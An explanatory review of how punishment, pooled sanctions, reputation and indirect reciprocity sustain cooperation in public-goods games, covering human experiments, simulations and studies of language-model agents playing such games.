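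The model assumes that people can leave the game for a safe income, which many public goods don't allow; nobody can opt out of a changing climate, for example. It also lets only contributors punish, and they can punish only free-riders and people who fail to punish. If every type can punish every other type, the option to punish no longer increases cooperation, and selection often favours antisocial punishment. The original result therefore depends on a restriction that players in most experiments don't face.

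#### Sanctions funded in advance

In a 2010 model by Sigmund and colleagues, players pay into a punishment fund before the public-goods game begins. This is called pool punishment, in contrast to the peer punishment discussed so far. Players who contribute to the public good but not to the fund are visible even if nobody free-rides, so the fund can fine them too. Fining them can prevent the slow disappearance of punishers that undermines peer punishment.

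Players pay for the fund even when there is nobody to punish. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) study a version of the game with groups of five and r = 3. A contributor pays 1, and the other four members share the return of 3. If everyone contributes, each player earns 2. If they all also support a fund at a cost of 0.7 each, they each earn 1.3.

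| | Peer punishment | Fund that also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff when everyone contributes | 2 | 1.3 |
| Can others see who isn't paying for punishment? | Only when someone free-rides | In every round |
| Main weakness | Punishers can disappear by chance, which lets free-riders return | Members pay even if there is no one to punish |

Peer punishment is more efficient while it lasts, but pool punishment, which is paid for from a shared fund, is more stable. Sasaki and colleagues report that people are also more likely to prefer pool punishment when it includes fines for those who don't pay into the fund. But this solution assumes that the group already regards not paying as an offence. They argue that models of pool punishment need to explain how such a rule arises instead of taking it for granted.

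An institution can also save money by fining fewer people. James Andreoni and Laura Gee proposed a "hired gun", an outside enforcer who fines only the group's lowest contributor. If the fine is large enough, each member wants to contribute at least as much as the second-lowest contributor, which can push contributions up until everyone gives everything. The members still have to agree to hire the enforcer and share the cost.

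#### Institutions that others can see

García and Traulsen allowed players to support a fund against free-riders, a fund against contributors, both or neither. They first assumed that players couldn't see which funds existed before deciding whether to contribute. Free-riders who supported a fund against contributors could then invade, which was impossible in Sigmund and colleagues' model because it had no such fund. Average cooperation fell by about six percentage points. García and Traulsen call this a collapse, which is accurate for individual episodes in the simulations but overstates the average change.

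The result was very different when players could see the funds and respond to them. Two types came to dominate the population. Supporters pay for the fund against free-riders and contribute. Opportunists never pay for it, and contribute only if somebody else has. When one supporter is enough to establish a fund, a supporter always earns

3 − 1 − 0.7 = 1.3

An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of the other four group members is a supporter, and nothing otherwise. If opportunists make up a share x of the population, their average payoff is 2(1 − x⁴). Supporters and opportunists earn the same when x is 77%. At that point, 23% of players support the fund, and 73% of groups contain at least one supporter and therefore cooperate.

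Supporting the fund is now a volunteer's dilemma. Free-riding on the fund persists but no longer destroys cooperation, because opportunists need supporters and earn less when supporters are rare. Players who always contribute lose out in groups without a fund, and those who never contribute are fined in groups that have one. Supporting a fund that punishes contributors also leaves a player worse off, because the existing types keep cooperating and fining free-riders.

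The average payoff is still only 1.3, the same as if everyone paid for the fund. In groups of twenty, the same formula gives about 5% supporters and a fund in 67% of groups. So few supporters are enough because, in the model, a single supporter can pay 0.7 to establish a fund that fines any number of free-riders 1.5 each. A real institution would need more money to police a larger group. García and Traulsen also assume that institutions work as intended, and acknowledge that corruption could change this.

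Some experimental evidence suggests that groups can learn to coordinate their punishment. In Baum and Richerson (2025), *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, groups of ten students played anonymously for ten rounds, and fines had more effect when more members joined in. Each group passed on what it had learned to the next, either through written advice or through members who stayed on. Successive groups became better at punishing together. The students could also send each other messages in every round, so the experiment doesn't show whether coordinated punishment would develop without communication.

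### Fines that cost nobody anything

In some simulations, punishing free-riders doesn't lower anyone else's payoff. For example, in *LMFPPO-UBP*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained learning agents on a grid, where each agent plays in five overlapping groups of five. A free-rider loses 0.5 for each of its four neighbours who contributes. Cooperation took over when r reached about 4.3, compared with about 5 without the fine.

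Most of this improvement follows from the deterrence condition. An agent that free-rides in all five groups gains 5(1 − r/5), or 5 − r. If half its neighbours contribute, its fines total 1, so contributing is better when r is above 4. For a fine of 0.3 per neighbour, the same calculation gives a threshold of 4.4, and the simulated threshold was 4.5. When Yang and colleagues raised the fine to 1.1, full cooperation appeared at r = 3.0, collapsed at 3.1 and returned at higher values, so a larger fine also made learning less predictable.

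In *The evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods game with tolerant punishment* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), an outside institution fines free-riders only in groups with a low average reputation. At r = 2.5, a free-rider gains 0.5 per group, yet a fine of 0.25 was enough for cooperation to survive. Such a small fine could work because players also prefer to copy people with good reputations. The tolerance itself doesn't seem to help, since cooperation increased when the institution tolerated free-riding in fewer groups.

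Both models help determine how large a fine needs to be, but they leave out the decisions that cause trouble in groups of people. Nobody bears the cost of imposing fines, risks revenge or has to find out who contributed, and the rules exclude antisocial punishment. This may be acceptable in the traffic and energy networks that Yang and colleagues have in mind, where a designer can set the agents' rewards. A group of people would first have to fund an enforcer, which is another public good.

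## When does reputation stabilise cooperation?

Group members who can't fine a free-rider may still be able to refuse to help her. Suppose they also deal with each other in pairs, and that helping someone lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2. A contributor who refuses to help the free-rider leaves her 2 worse off and is 1 better off herself. Unlike withholding from the pool, this doesn't reduce the other contributors' payoffs.

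Anyone who has heard about the free-riding can refuse to help the free-rider, even if they were never in the same group. Indirect reciprocity can therefore protect a public good if people need each other's help in other parts of their lives.

### Alternating a public good with private help

Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck tested this idea in 2002 with 114 students in 19 groups of six. *Human Cooperative Behavior* (Semmann, 2003) describes the experiment in full. In a public-goods round, each student chose whether to pay DM 2.50 into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided among all six, so contributing cost a student a net DM 1.67. In a helping round, each student could give up DM 2.50 so that another student received DM 4. The students kept the same pseudonyms throughout, and before deciding whether to help, they saw the receiver's record in both games. Students never got a chance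 to help anyone who could help them, which ruled out direct repayment.

Ten groups alternated between public-goods and helping rounds for 16 rounds. The other nine played eight public-goods rounds, then eight helping rounds. Contributions fell in these nine groups, as they usually do, but did not fall significantly in the alternating groups, which also earned more from the pool. Students were more likely to refuse help to someone who had just failed to contribute. Help was worth DM 4, so a contribution paid for itself if it raised a student's chance of receiving help by a total of 42 percentage points over the next one or more helping rounds.

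All 19 groups then played four more public-goods rounds. The experimenters told ten of the groups that no more helping rounds would follow. Contributions fell in those groups but stayed high in the other nine. This is good evidence that the prospect of needing help kept contributions high, because the groups differed only in what they had been told to expect.

A distant reward doesn't seem to be enough to sustain contributions. In the nine groups that started with eight public-goods rounds, contributions declined even though the students knew that they would play both games and even though those who contributed less did receive less help later.

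Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, describes a follow-up with 20 groups in which each student had two pseudonyms. They used one in both the public-goods game and the helping game, and the other only in some of the public-goods rounds. Students contributed much more under the name they also used in the helping game, evidently to protect their reputation.

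### Why refusing help can pay

Fining free-riders costs the punisher money, so players have a reason to leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free-riding. A player who refuses to help a free-rider keeps her money. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) modelled this difference in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*.

In the model, members of a group of n first decide whether to contribute to a public good, at a net cost of K each. A period of mutual aid follows, in which one randomly chosen member needs help and each of the others can give her b at a cost of c. After each period, another follows with probability δ. "Shunners" contribute and then help only members in good standing. A member who doesn't contribute permanently loses her good standing. One who contributes but later fails to help somebody in good standing loses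 hers only until she next helps.

If members who mean to help fail to do so with probability e, a population of Shunners can resist players who neither contribute nor help when

(n − 1)/n × (b − c) × (1 − e)(1 − δe)/(1 − δ) > K

The left side is the value of being included in mutual aid. In a group of 100 with b = 2 and c = 1, this value is almost 1 per period if nobody makes mistakes. Mutual aid lasts 20 periods on average when δ is 0.95, so even with a 5% error rate it is worth about 18 in total. Members will contribute to stay included if contributing costs 5, as in one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples.

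Players who contribute and then help everyone can't replace the Shunners either. Whenever somebody has lost her good standing by mistake, these players give up c to help her and the Shunners don't. Mistakes therefore give the Shunners an advantage. When players instead punish with fines that also reduce their own payoffs, mistakes put the punishers at a disadvantage, because they have to fine more often.

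#### What the argument needs

For reputation to stabilise cooperation, mutual aid has to be valuable and last long enough, and people must have a reason to keep giving it. Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out players who contribute to the public good but then help nobody, and that cooperation breaks down when such players appear.

Under Panchanathan and Boyd's rule, players who contribute but never help lose their good standing. They would be a serious problem if they kept it. In a large group without mistakes, such a player receives b on average in the first period and almost nothing afterwards, while a Shunner gains b − c in every period. The Shunner does better if δb is greater than c. If b is twice c, mutual aid must therefore last more than two periods on average. Mutual aid can support a public good only if it is stable in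 its own right.

The condition also doesn't include the value of the public good. Panchanathan and Boyd point out that the threat of exclusion could equally sustain a custom that burdens people more than it benefits the group.

The model also doesn't explain how people begin to link the two activities. Suppose a few Shunners join a population whose members help each other but ignore the public good. The Shunners refuse to help their neighbours, who haven't contributed. The neighbours think these refusals are unjustified and stop helping the Shunners. The longer mutual aid lasts, the more the Shunners lose, so the long relationships that protect them against free-riders also make it harder for them to spread in such a population. Panchanathan and Boyd suggest that competition between groups, or the spread of ideas from more successful groups, could lead people to link the two.

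### Judging a refusal

Refusing to help a free-rider can damage the refuser's reputation unless other people accept the refusal as justified. Suppose that Bob free-rides, Alice refuses to help him, and Carol sees her refuse. Under a rule called image scoring, Carol considers only the refusal and counts it against Alice, so she may refuse to help Alice next, even though Alice contributed. Under a standing rule, Carol also considers that Bob was a free-rider, so Alice keeps her good reputation.

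*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) compares image scoring with simple standing and stern judging, two rules that also depend on the potential recipient's reputation. The table shows the reputation each rule assigns to the potential helper.

| What she does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps someone good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses someone good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
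| Helps someone bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses someone bad | Bad | Good | Good |

Simple standing and stern judging belong to the "leading eight", a set of norms that Ohtsuki and Iwasa found could sustain cooperation when everyone agrees on each person's reputation. Image scoring is unstable because refusing to help free-riders damages a person's own reputation.

This weakness may not appear in a model that restricts agents' choices. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents under image scoring learned to help partners with good reputations, but the simulation required them to refuse partners with bad ones, so they could not learn that helping everyone would have protected their own reputations.

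#### What people do

People seem to judge others more by image scoring than by standing. Milinski describes an experiment in which each group of six included a seventh player who was secretly instructed never to help. Other players refused to help this person. Under a standing rule they should have kept their good reputations, but their groupmates penalised them almost as often as image scoring predicts. The refusers seemed to expect this, since they compensated by refusing other people less often.

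Milinski's explanation is that a standing rule requires too much information. To judge whether Alice's refusal to help Bob was justified, Carol needs to know whether Bob deserved it. If Bob's bad reputation comes from refusing someone else, she also needs to know about that person, and so on. A score is easier to use. If someone has helped 15 more times than she has refused, her record still looks good when a few of her decisions are missing.

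Among people, refusing to help a free-rider therefore has a small downside, although the person who refuses can still come out ahead. In the experiment with alternating games, a student who refused to help saved DM 2.50. She gained overall if the refusal lowered her own chance of receiving DM 4 by less than 62.5 percentage points in total.

#### When opinions differ

Standing rules can also let one mistake cause further disagreements when people form their own opinions. Suppose Carol wrongly believes Bob contributed, while Dave knows he didn't. When Alice refuses to help Bob, Carol thinks worse of her and Dave doesn't. If Carol then refuses to help Alice, Dave thinks worse of Carol, so the mistake about Bob has led to disagreements about both Alice and Carol.

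*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how such disagreements multiply under the leading eight. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* finds that these disagreements can split a population into subgroups that hardly cooperate with each other. It also finds that using a finer scale than "good" and "bad" can help.

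Under image scoring, Carol's mistake about Bob wouldn't affect her opinion of Alice. Carol and Dave would both mark Alice down, which is unfair but keeps them in agreement. Stern judging is the most prone to disagreement, because people can lose their reputations by helping as well as by refusing. If Alice helps Bob, everyone approves of her under simple standing, whatever they think of him, but under stern judging Carol approves and Dave disapproves.

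In *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Righi and Takács (2018) simulated agents playing the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. The stern judging strategy always died out. They think agents using it got trapped in cycles of misinterpretation. A simpler strategy, which copied how the partner had last treated a mutual acquaintance, did better. However, tit-for-tat came to dominate almost every simulation that included it, as long as agents remembered their partners' moves perfectly. Reputation was most useful to agents who couldn't rely on their own experience.

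*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) works out which norms are stable when people make mistakes in acting or in judging. The result assumes public assessment, meaning that when an observer misjudges someone, everybody shares the wrong opinion. It therefore doesn't cover cases where people disagree about someone's reputation.

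### When the only response is to leave the pool

In some groups, members do no private favours for each other, so they cannot single out a free-rider by refusing one. Wei and colleagues studied what players in such groups should do when they know their groupmates' reputations but can respond only by withholding contributions from the pool, which also harms innocent members.

In groups of three with r = 2 and error rates of 2%, Wei and colleagues found 656 stable combinations of a norm and a cooperative strategy. Only 128 of these were still stable at r = 1.1. In all 128, players contribute when both groupmates are good, but a player in good standing withholds when exactly one of them is bad. They call this rule "all good, help; one bad, halt". Populations that followed it earned more than 90% of the maximum, because free-riders gained little and so stayed rare. The norms could differ on how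 to act when both groupmates were bad, since this seldom happened. A similar pattern appeared in groups of four.

Such a strict rule would be less practical in larger groups. If 95% of the population is in good standing, all of a player's groupmates are in good standing 90% of the time in a group of three, but only 63% in a group of ten and less than 1% in a group of 100.

Cooperation in groups also depends on people being able to recover from a bad reputation. With 12 of the 128 combinations, a population that starts with too many bad reputations ends up with almost nobody in good standing, because the norm gives people with bad reputations little chance to recover while most others have bad reputations too. In the corresponding two-player models, populations recover from any starting point. Someone occasionally gets a good reputation they don't deserve, and others can then improve their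 own reputations by helping that person.

In the spatial model in *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a player's reputation depends on both her own conduct and her neighbours' reputations. The multiplication factor also depends on reputation. A higher multiplication factor means a player gets more back from her own contribution, so cooperation in such a model could increase even if nobody treated reputable people differently.

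#### Adding fines and the option to stay out

Players who can stay out of a game have another way to avoid free-riders. Podder, Righi and Pancotto (2021), in *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game*, simulated groups of five with r = 3 and an income of 1 for anyone who stayed out. Without reputation or fines, players contributed about 20% of the time. The rate rose to about 40% when they could see the average reputation of their groupmates, but only under a norm that ranked free-riders below players who stayed out. The most common cooperative strategy was then to contribute in groups with a good enough reputation and stay out of the rest. Under the other norms, players found it harder to recognise groups of free-riders.

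When players had reputations and could also fine each other, contributing became the most common action, even though players could fine contributors as well as free-riders. Fines without reputation had reduced cooperation. Most players with both never fined anybody, which Podder and colleagues take as evidence that reputation can replace most punishment.

Second-order free-riding persisted, however. Players who imposed fines soon switched to strategies that didn't, but random changes of strategy, at a rate of 10%, kept producing new punishers. Cooperation was lower when these changes were rarer.

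People also punish less when reputation matters. The Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006) describes an experiment in which participants preferred groups that had both reputation and fines, and they fined only the worst free-riders.

### Cleaning a river in public

In most of these experiments, people only decide whether or how much to contribute. Researchers at DeepMind used a video game called Clean Up, in which players also have to decide when and where to do the work. Five players collect apples from an orchard. Pollution builds up in a nearby river and slows the apples' growth, so somebody has to leave the orchard to clean the river.

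*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) and *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) report the same experiment, in which 120 people in 24 groups played seven two-minute episodes in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, each player had their own colour, and a display showed how much everyone had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and the display showed only the player's own cleaning. The researchers also trained 120 learning agents for each condition. They measured success by the group's total score.

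| Average per episode | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| People: group score | 1,227 | 982 |
| People: steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 |
| Agents: group score | 604 | 339 |
| Agents: steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 |

(The agents' episodes had different settings, so their scores aren't comparable with people's.)

Anonymous groups of people still scored 80% as much as identifiable ones, so Hughes and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that anonymity destroys cooperation. Clean Up also gives selfish players some reason to work. People who were the only serious cleaners in their group collected 150 apples on average, compared with 110 each in groups where nobody cleaned much. The incentive to free-ride appeared when others were cleaning, since a lone free-rider collected 466 apples, compared with 372 each when everyone cleaned.

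The experiment also doesn't isolate reputation in the sense of information that reaches outsiders, because the same five people played together throughout. Players could fine each other in both conditions, giving up 4 points to take away 40, and free-riders were easier to target when players had different colours. Still, participants said they cared more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.8).

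#### What the researchers built into the agents

Besides their score from apples, the agents received an internal reward:

−α × (how far the agent's recent cleaning is below the group average) − β × (how far it is above)

At any one time, an agent is penalised either for falling behind (α) or for getting ahead (β). On average α was 2.7 and β was 0.18, so an agent lost about 15 times as much by falling behind as by getting ahead. The researchers therefore built in both the motive to keep up and the use of cleaning as the measure. In the anonymous condition, they added noise to the information about other agents' cleaning, so it isn't surprising that a motive based on that information had less effect.

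The agents had to discover how much to clean and how to divide the work. If nobody cleans, everyone is average and the penalty is zero, so the motive alone doesn't guarantee a clean river. In the identifiable condition, both people and agents took turns cleaning more often, and groups that took turns more scored higher. Neither people nor agents divided the river into territories, though that would also have worked.

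Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn because players in the orchard can see a cleaner leave the river and soon notice fewer apples. The agents' motive may also have encouraged it, since an agent that hasn't cleaned for a while is penalised for falling behind the average and can remove the penalty by taking a turn. The 2021 account presents turn-taking as a successful prediction of the model. The 2025 account claims less and acknowledges that people may have cooperated for reasons other than reputation.

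### Signing up where the neighbours can see

Yoeli and colleagues studied how reputation affects cooperation outside the laboratory in *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2014). They worked with a Californian electricity company that wanted residents to let it restrict their air conditioners when demand was high. Taking part was slightly inconvenient but helped prevent blackouts for everyone. Residents signed up on sheets in shared areas, usually next to the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and unit number, and others for a code that only the researchers could match to a person.

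Of the 1,408 residents, 3.0% signed up when identified by code and 8.8% when identified by name. The company had previously offered $25 for signing up, which Yoeli and colleagues estimate raised participation by only about 0.9 percentage points. Most residents still didn't sign up when their neighbours could see who had.

Asking for names had more effect where reputation probably mattered more. It raised participation from 4.8% to 11.4% in apartment buildings, where neighbours often meet, but only from 2.4% to 3.8% in houses. Participation rose from 2.4% to 9.9% among owners, but only from 4.5% to 5.9% among renters, who tend to move sooner. The increases for houses and renters weren't statistically significant. These groups may differ in other ways, but the pattern remained when Yoeli and colleagues controlled for several of those differences.

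Another test is harder to interpret. A further 1,005 residents received letters that didn't describe the programme as a public good. As Yoeli and colleagues had predicted, using names instead of codes had a smaller effect on participation. But the effect shrank because participation with codes was higher, at 6.1%, while participation with names was almost the same as before, at 8.6%. Concern for reputation doesn't explain why leaving out the public benefit would make anonymous residents more willing to sign up.

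The experiment also didn't test whether neighbours treated people who signed up any better. Yoeli and colleagues report that whether visibility increases contributions can depend on such treatment. In an American laboratory, players contributed a great deal when their partners in later two-person games could see their contributions. Visibility had no such effect when the experiment was run with students in Romania, who did not sanction those who had behaved badly.

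## Do these mechanisms work among language-model agents?

Researchers can describe almost any game to a language model, so they can test the same agents under several mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four games and told each model to maximise its own points. The games were a three-player public-goods game with r = 1.5, the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game between an investor and a business partner, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by undercutting the other.

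The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. All of them are older than their makers' current models, and GPT-4o dates from May 2024. Payoffs in the table are scaled so that 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All four games | All four games, after selection | Public-goods game | Public-goods game, after selection |
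|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Repetition with the same players | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Reputation: partners' own records | 0.32 | – | 0.17 | – |
| Reputation: also the records of partners' past partners | 0.23 | – | 0.10 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

In the public-goods game, the score is also the share of choices that were contributions, because each contribution adds the same amount to the group's total. In repeated games, earlier rounds count for more. The "after selection" columns give estimates of what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most.

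### How much depends on the instructions?

Without a mechanism, the models contributed only 3% of the time. Huynh and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in October 2026. They tested Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in the collective-risk game. In this game, six players have 40 units each. If they don't put 120 units into a pool together, they lose their savings with probability p. The Claude, Gemini and GPT models are older than the current generation.

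When p is zero, there is no disaster to prevent, and contributions are lost without helping any player. Yet four of the five models gave away about half of their money or more.

The two experiments gave the models different instructions. In their standard prompt, Huynh and colleagues called the pool a "climate account" and said the group "must" reach the target, but they never told the player what to aim for. In a second version, they replaced the loaded words with neutral ones. In a third, they kept the neutral words and added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

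| Units given at zero risk, out of 40 | Standard prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and a selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The stated goal accounted for most of the difference, and it probably explains most of the conflict between the two studies. The studies also used different models and games, which may matter too. Grok 4.20 gave away nearly everything under all three prompts, so instructions can't be the whole explanation.

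It's also unclear why the added sentence worked. It may have made the models selfish, or it may have just given them a clear goal. At zero risk, even a player who cared only about the group would give nothing. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they would have had to test a group goal too to tell these explanations apart. Either way, a measure of how cooperative language models are means little unless we know what the models were asked to do.

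### Do the models respond to incentives?

Even with the selfish goal, most of the models barely adjusted their contributions to the size of the risk. At a risk of 10%, a player who gives nothing keeps an average of 36 units even if the group misses the target, while a player who gives an equal share of the target keeps 20. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still gave about 20 units, the same as at 90%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave substantially less at the lower risk, contributing 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

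A very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid even a small chance of losing everything. The models seem to have understood which choice paid more on average. Huynh and colleagues asked them in separate questions, using the standard prompt, whether contributing or keeping the money gave the higher average payoff. The Claude, Gemini and GPT models usually answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

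Another test placed one model among five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the model can't reach the target alone. If they each give 4 units every round, they reach it in six rounds without help. The model should give nothing in either case, but no model did so consistently. Models played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best choice happened to be contributing an equal share of the target.

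This standard is somewhat harsh, because the models didn't know that their partners were following a script and might reasonably have contributed in early rounds to encourage them. But contributing is wasteful once the target is safe or out of reach. After that point, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models gave about one unit or less per game, while Qwen3-235B gave 8 to 12 and Grok 4.20 gave 11 to 16. The prompt didn't display the pool's total, so some of this waste may come from arithmetic errors.

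Most of the models reacted to their partners. When partners gave fixed amounts, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok 4.20, while risk explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half the variation for a player who always chose the best response. But GPT-5.6 Luna reacted without reciprocating. It gave 8.5 units when its partners gave nothing and only 4.5 when it had the most generous partners, which is profitable but gives partners no reason to be generous.

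#### A known last round

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether models look ahead to the end of a game. Models from the older Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, played ten rounds of the familiar four-player game with a marginal return of 0.4.

People's contributions in the same game fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' rose slightly on average at every size. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as the theory of repeated games suggests. Yet it almost never gave less in the last round, even when told explicitly in the prompt that it was the last.

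Teo concludes that the models recognise the general type of game and apply a fixed response, without updating their beliefs or reasoning backwards from the end. The lack of a last-round drop in contributions supports this, but the lack of decline across rounds is weaker evidence, because players who adjust to what others give can also keep contributions steady. For example, if every player gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average, a group that starts at 10 tokens each stays there. In a separate test, the largest model adjusted much like human conditional cooperators, raising its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token the others gave on average.

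Teo also notes that more capable models in another benchmark did defect in the last round. The failure to look ahead may therefore be specific to small or older models.

### Does repetition help?

When Tewolde and colleagues had the same models play together repeatedly, contributions to the public good rose from 3% to 33%. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose much more, from 10% to 77%. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models had access to the last three rounds.

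The difference may arise because cooperating in the three-player game requires more confidence in the others. With δ = 0.8, a player choosing between the grim trigger and permanent defection should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if she thinks her partner has at least a 25% chance of using the grim trigger. In the three-player game, she must think each of the two others has at least a 50% chance of using it. Patience can't explain the difference, because the grim trigger needs a δ of at least 0.5 in both games.

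The models' behavior also gave little reason to expect cooperation from other group members. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often free-rode in the first round of the public-goods game, even though they had been told that it could continue. Every combination of models played, so seven in eight groups contained at least one of these three.

### Can a longer history make things worse?

*The Memory Curse*, published in May 2026, reports that language models often cooperate less when they see more past rounds, although in theory one round of history is enough to sustain cooperation and a player can always ignore older rounds.

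The study used seven open models released between 2023 and 2025. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. They were prompted to maximise their total long-run payoff and to write out their reasoning before choosing. The table gives the percentage of choices in the public-goods game that were contributions, by the number of past rounds the models could see.

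| Model | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8% | 0% | 74% | 75% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 100% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4% | 90% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 47% | 44% | 20% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 73% | 75% | 23% | 4% |

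When they saw no history, six of the seven models contributed at most 11% of the time. Seeing one or two past rounds greatly increased contributions. When the history grew to 80 rounds, two models still cooperated almost all the time, but the other five cooperated less.

Across all four games, the study counts 18 of 28 combinations of model and game as showing the "memory curse", but this count treats small and large declines alike. In the trust game, for example, Mistral-7B fell only from 38% to 35% between 2 and 80 rounds, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 93% to 7%.

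#### Replacing the history

A long history could harm cooperation either because it makes the prompt longer or because it contains more defections. To test which, the researchers kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced all but the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds and nothing else | 2 real and 78 invented rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
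| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 51% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2% | 45% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 51% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 38% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 29% | 36% |

Cooperation recovered although the history was just as long, so length alone can't have caused the decline. The invented rounds also did more than remove old defections, because all five models cooperated more with 78 friendly rounds in view than with only the two real ones (middle column). A long history can therefore help or harm cooperation, depending on what happened in it.

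This makes the first few rounds very important, because an early run of defections stays in view and makes further defections more likely, which then add to the record. Ma and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the behavior of people who saw longer records.

An invented history isn't a good remedy because it deceives players about their partners. A model that believes its partner has always cooperated is easy to exploit. The researchers also didn't run this test in the public-goods game, where a record of mixed contributions may be harder to interpret.

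#### Short and long memories in the same group

In a mixed group of three copies of GPT-OSS-20B, the copy given two rounds of history contributed 38% of the time, while the two given 80 rounds contributed only 5% of the time.

*The Memory Curse* treats this as a sign that a short memory makes models forgiving. That may be true, but the player with the short memory earned about 0.33 less per round than its groupmates, because a contributor earns 1 less than a free-rider in the same group. Users who chose between the two versions by comparing scores within the group would pick the one that contributed less.

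#### Training a model to look ahead

In another test, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 passages of reasoning from the public-goods game. They chose passages that discussed future rounds and long-term benefits, but did not select directly for the action at the end of each passage.

With 80 rounds of history, the trained model contributed 99.9% of the time in the public-goods game, up from 50% before training. Cooperation also rose from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma. The training material included neither of these two games, so the model had evidently learned something more general than which action to choose in one game.

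The model may not have learned foresight, though. About 98% of the passages selected for their forward-looking style ended in a contribution, so it could have learned simply to cooperate. In the reported games it played with copies of itself, where foresight and simple cooperation lead to the same behaviour. A better test would pair it with players who never contribute. A model that looks ahead should eventually stop contributing, while one that has only learned to cooperate would keep contributing.

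### Does reasoning make models free-ride?

According to *The Memory Curse*, two 2025 papers, *Corrupted by reasoning* by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues and *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed in language models* by Li and Shirado, found that models built for reasoning can cooperate less than other models. This isn't very surprising, because a model that works through the payoffs of a one-shot dilemma will find that free-riding earns more.

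*The Memory Curse* offers a more direct comparison, because it tested the same models with and without written reasoning. In the second condition, the prompt asked only for an action. These are the percentages of choices that were contributions in the public-goods game:

| Model | No history, with reasoning | No history, without reasoning | 80 rounds, with reasoning | 80 rounds, without reasoning |
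|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4% | 100% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11% | 34% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 16% | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8% | 0% | 53% | 0% |

Most models contributed at least as much when they answered immediately as when they reasoned first. The differences were largest when the models had no history, where Llama-3.3-70B went from 3% with reasoning to 100% without it. But Gemma-3-12B contributed only when it reasoned, and the two GPT-OSS models did badly with a long history whether or not they reasoned.

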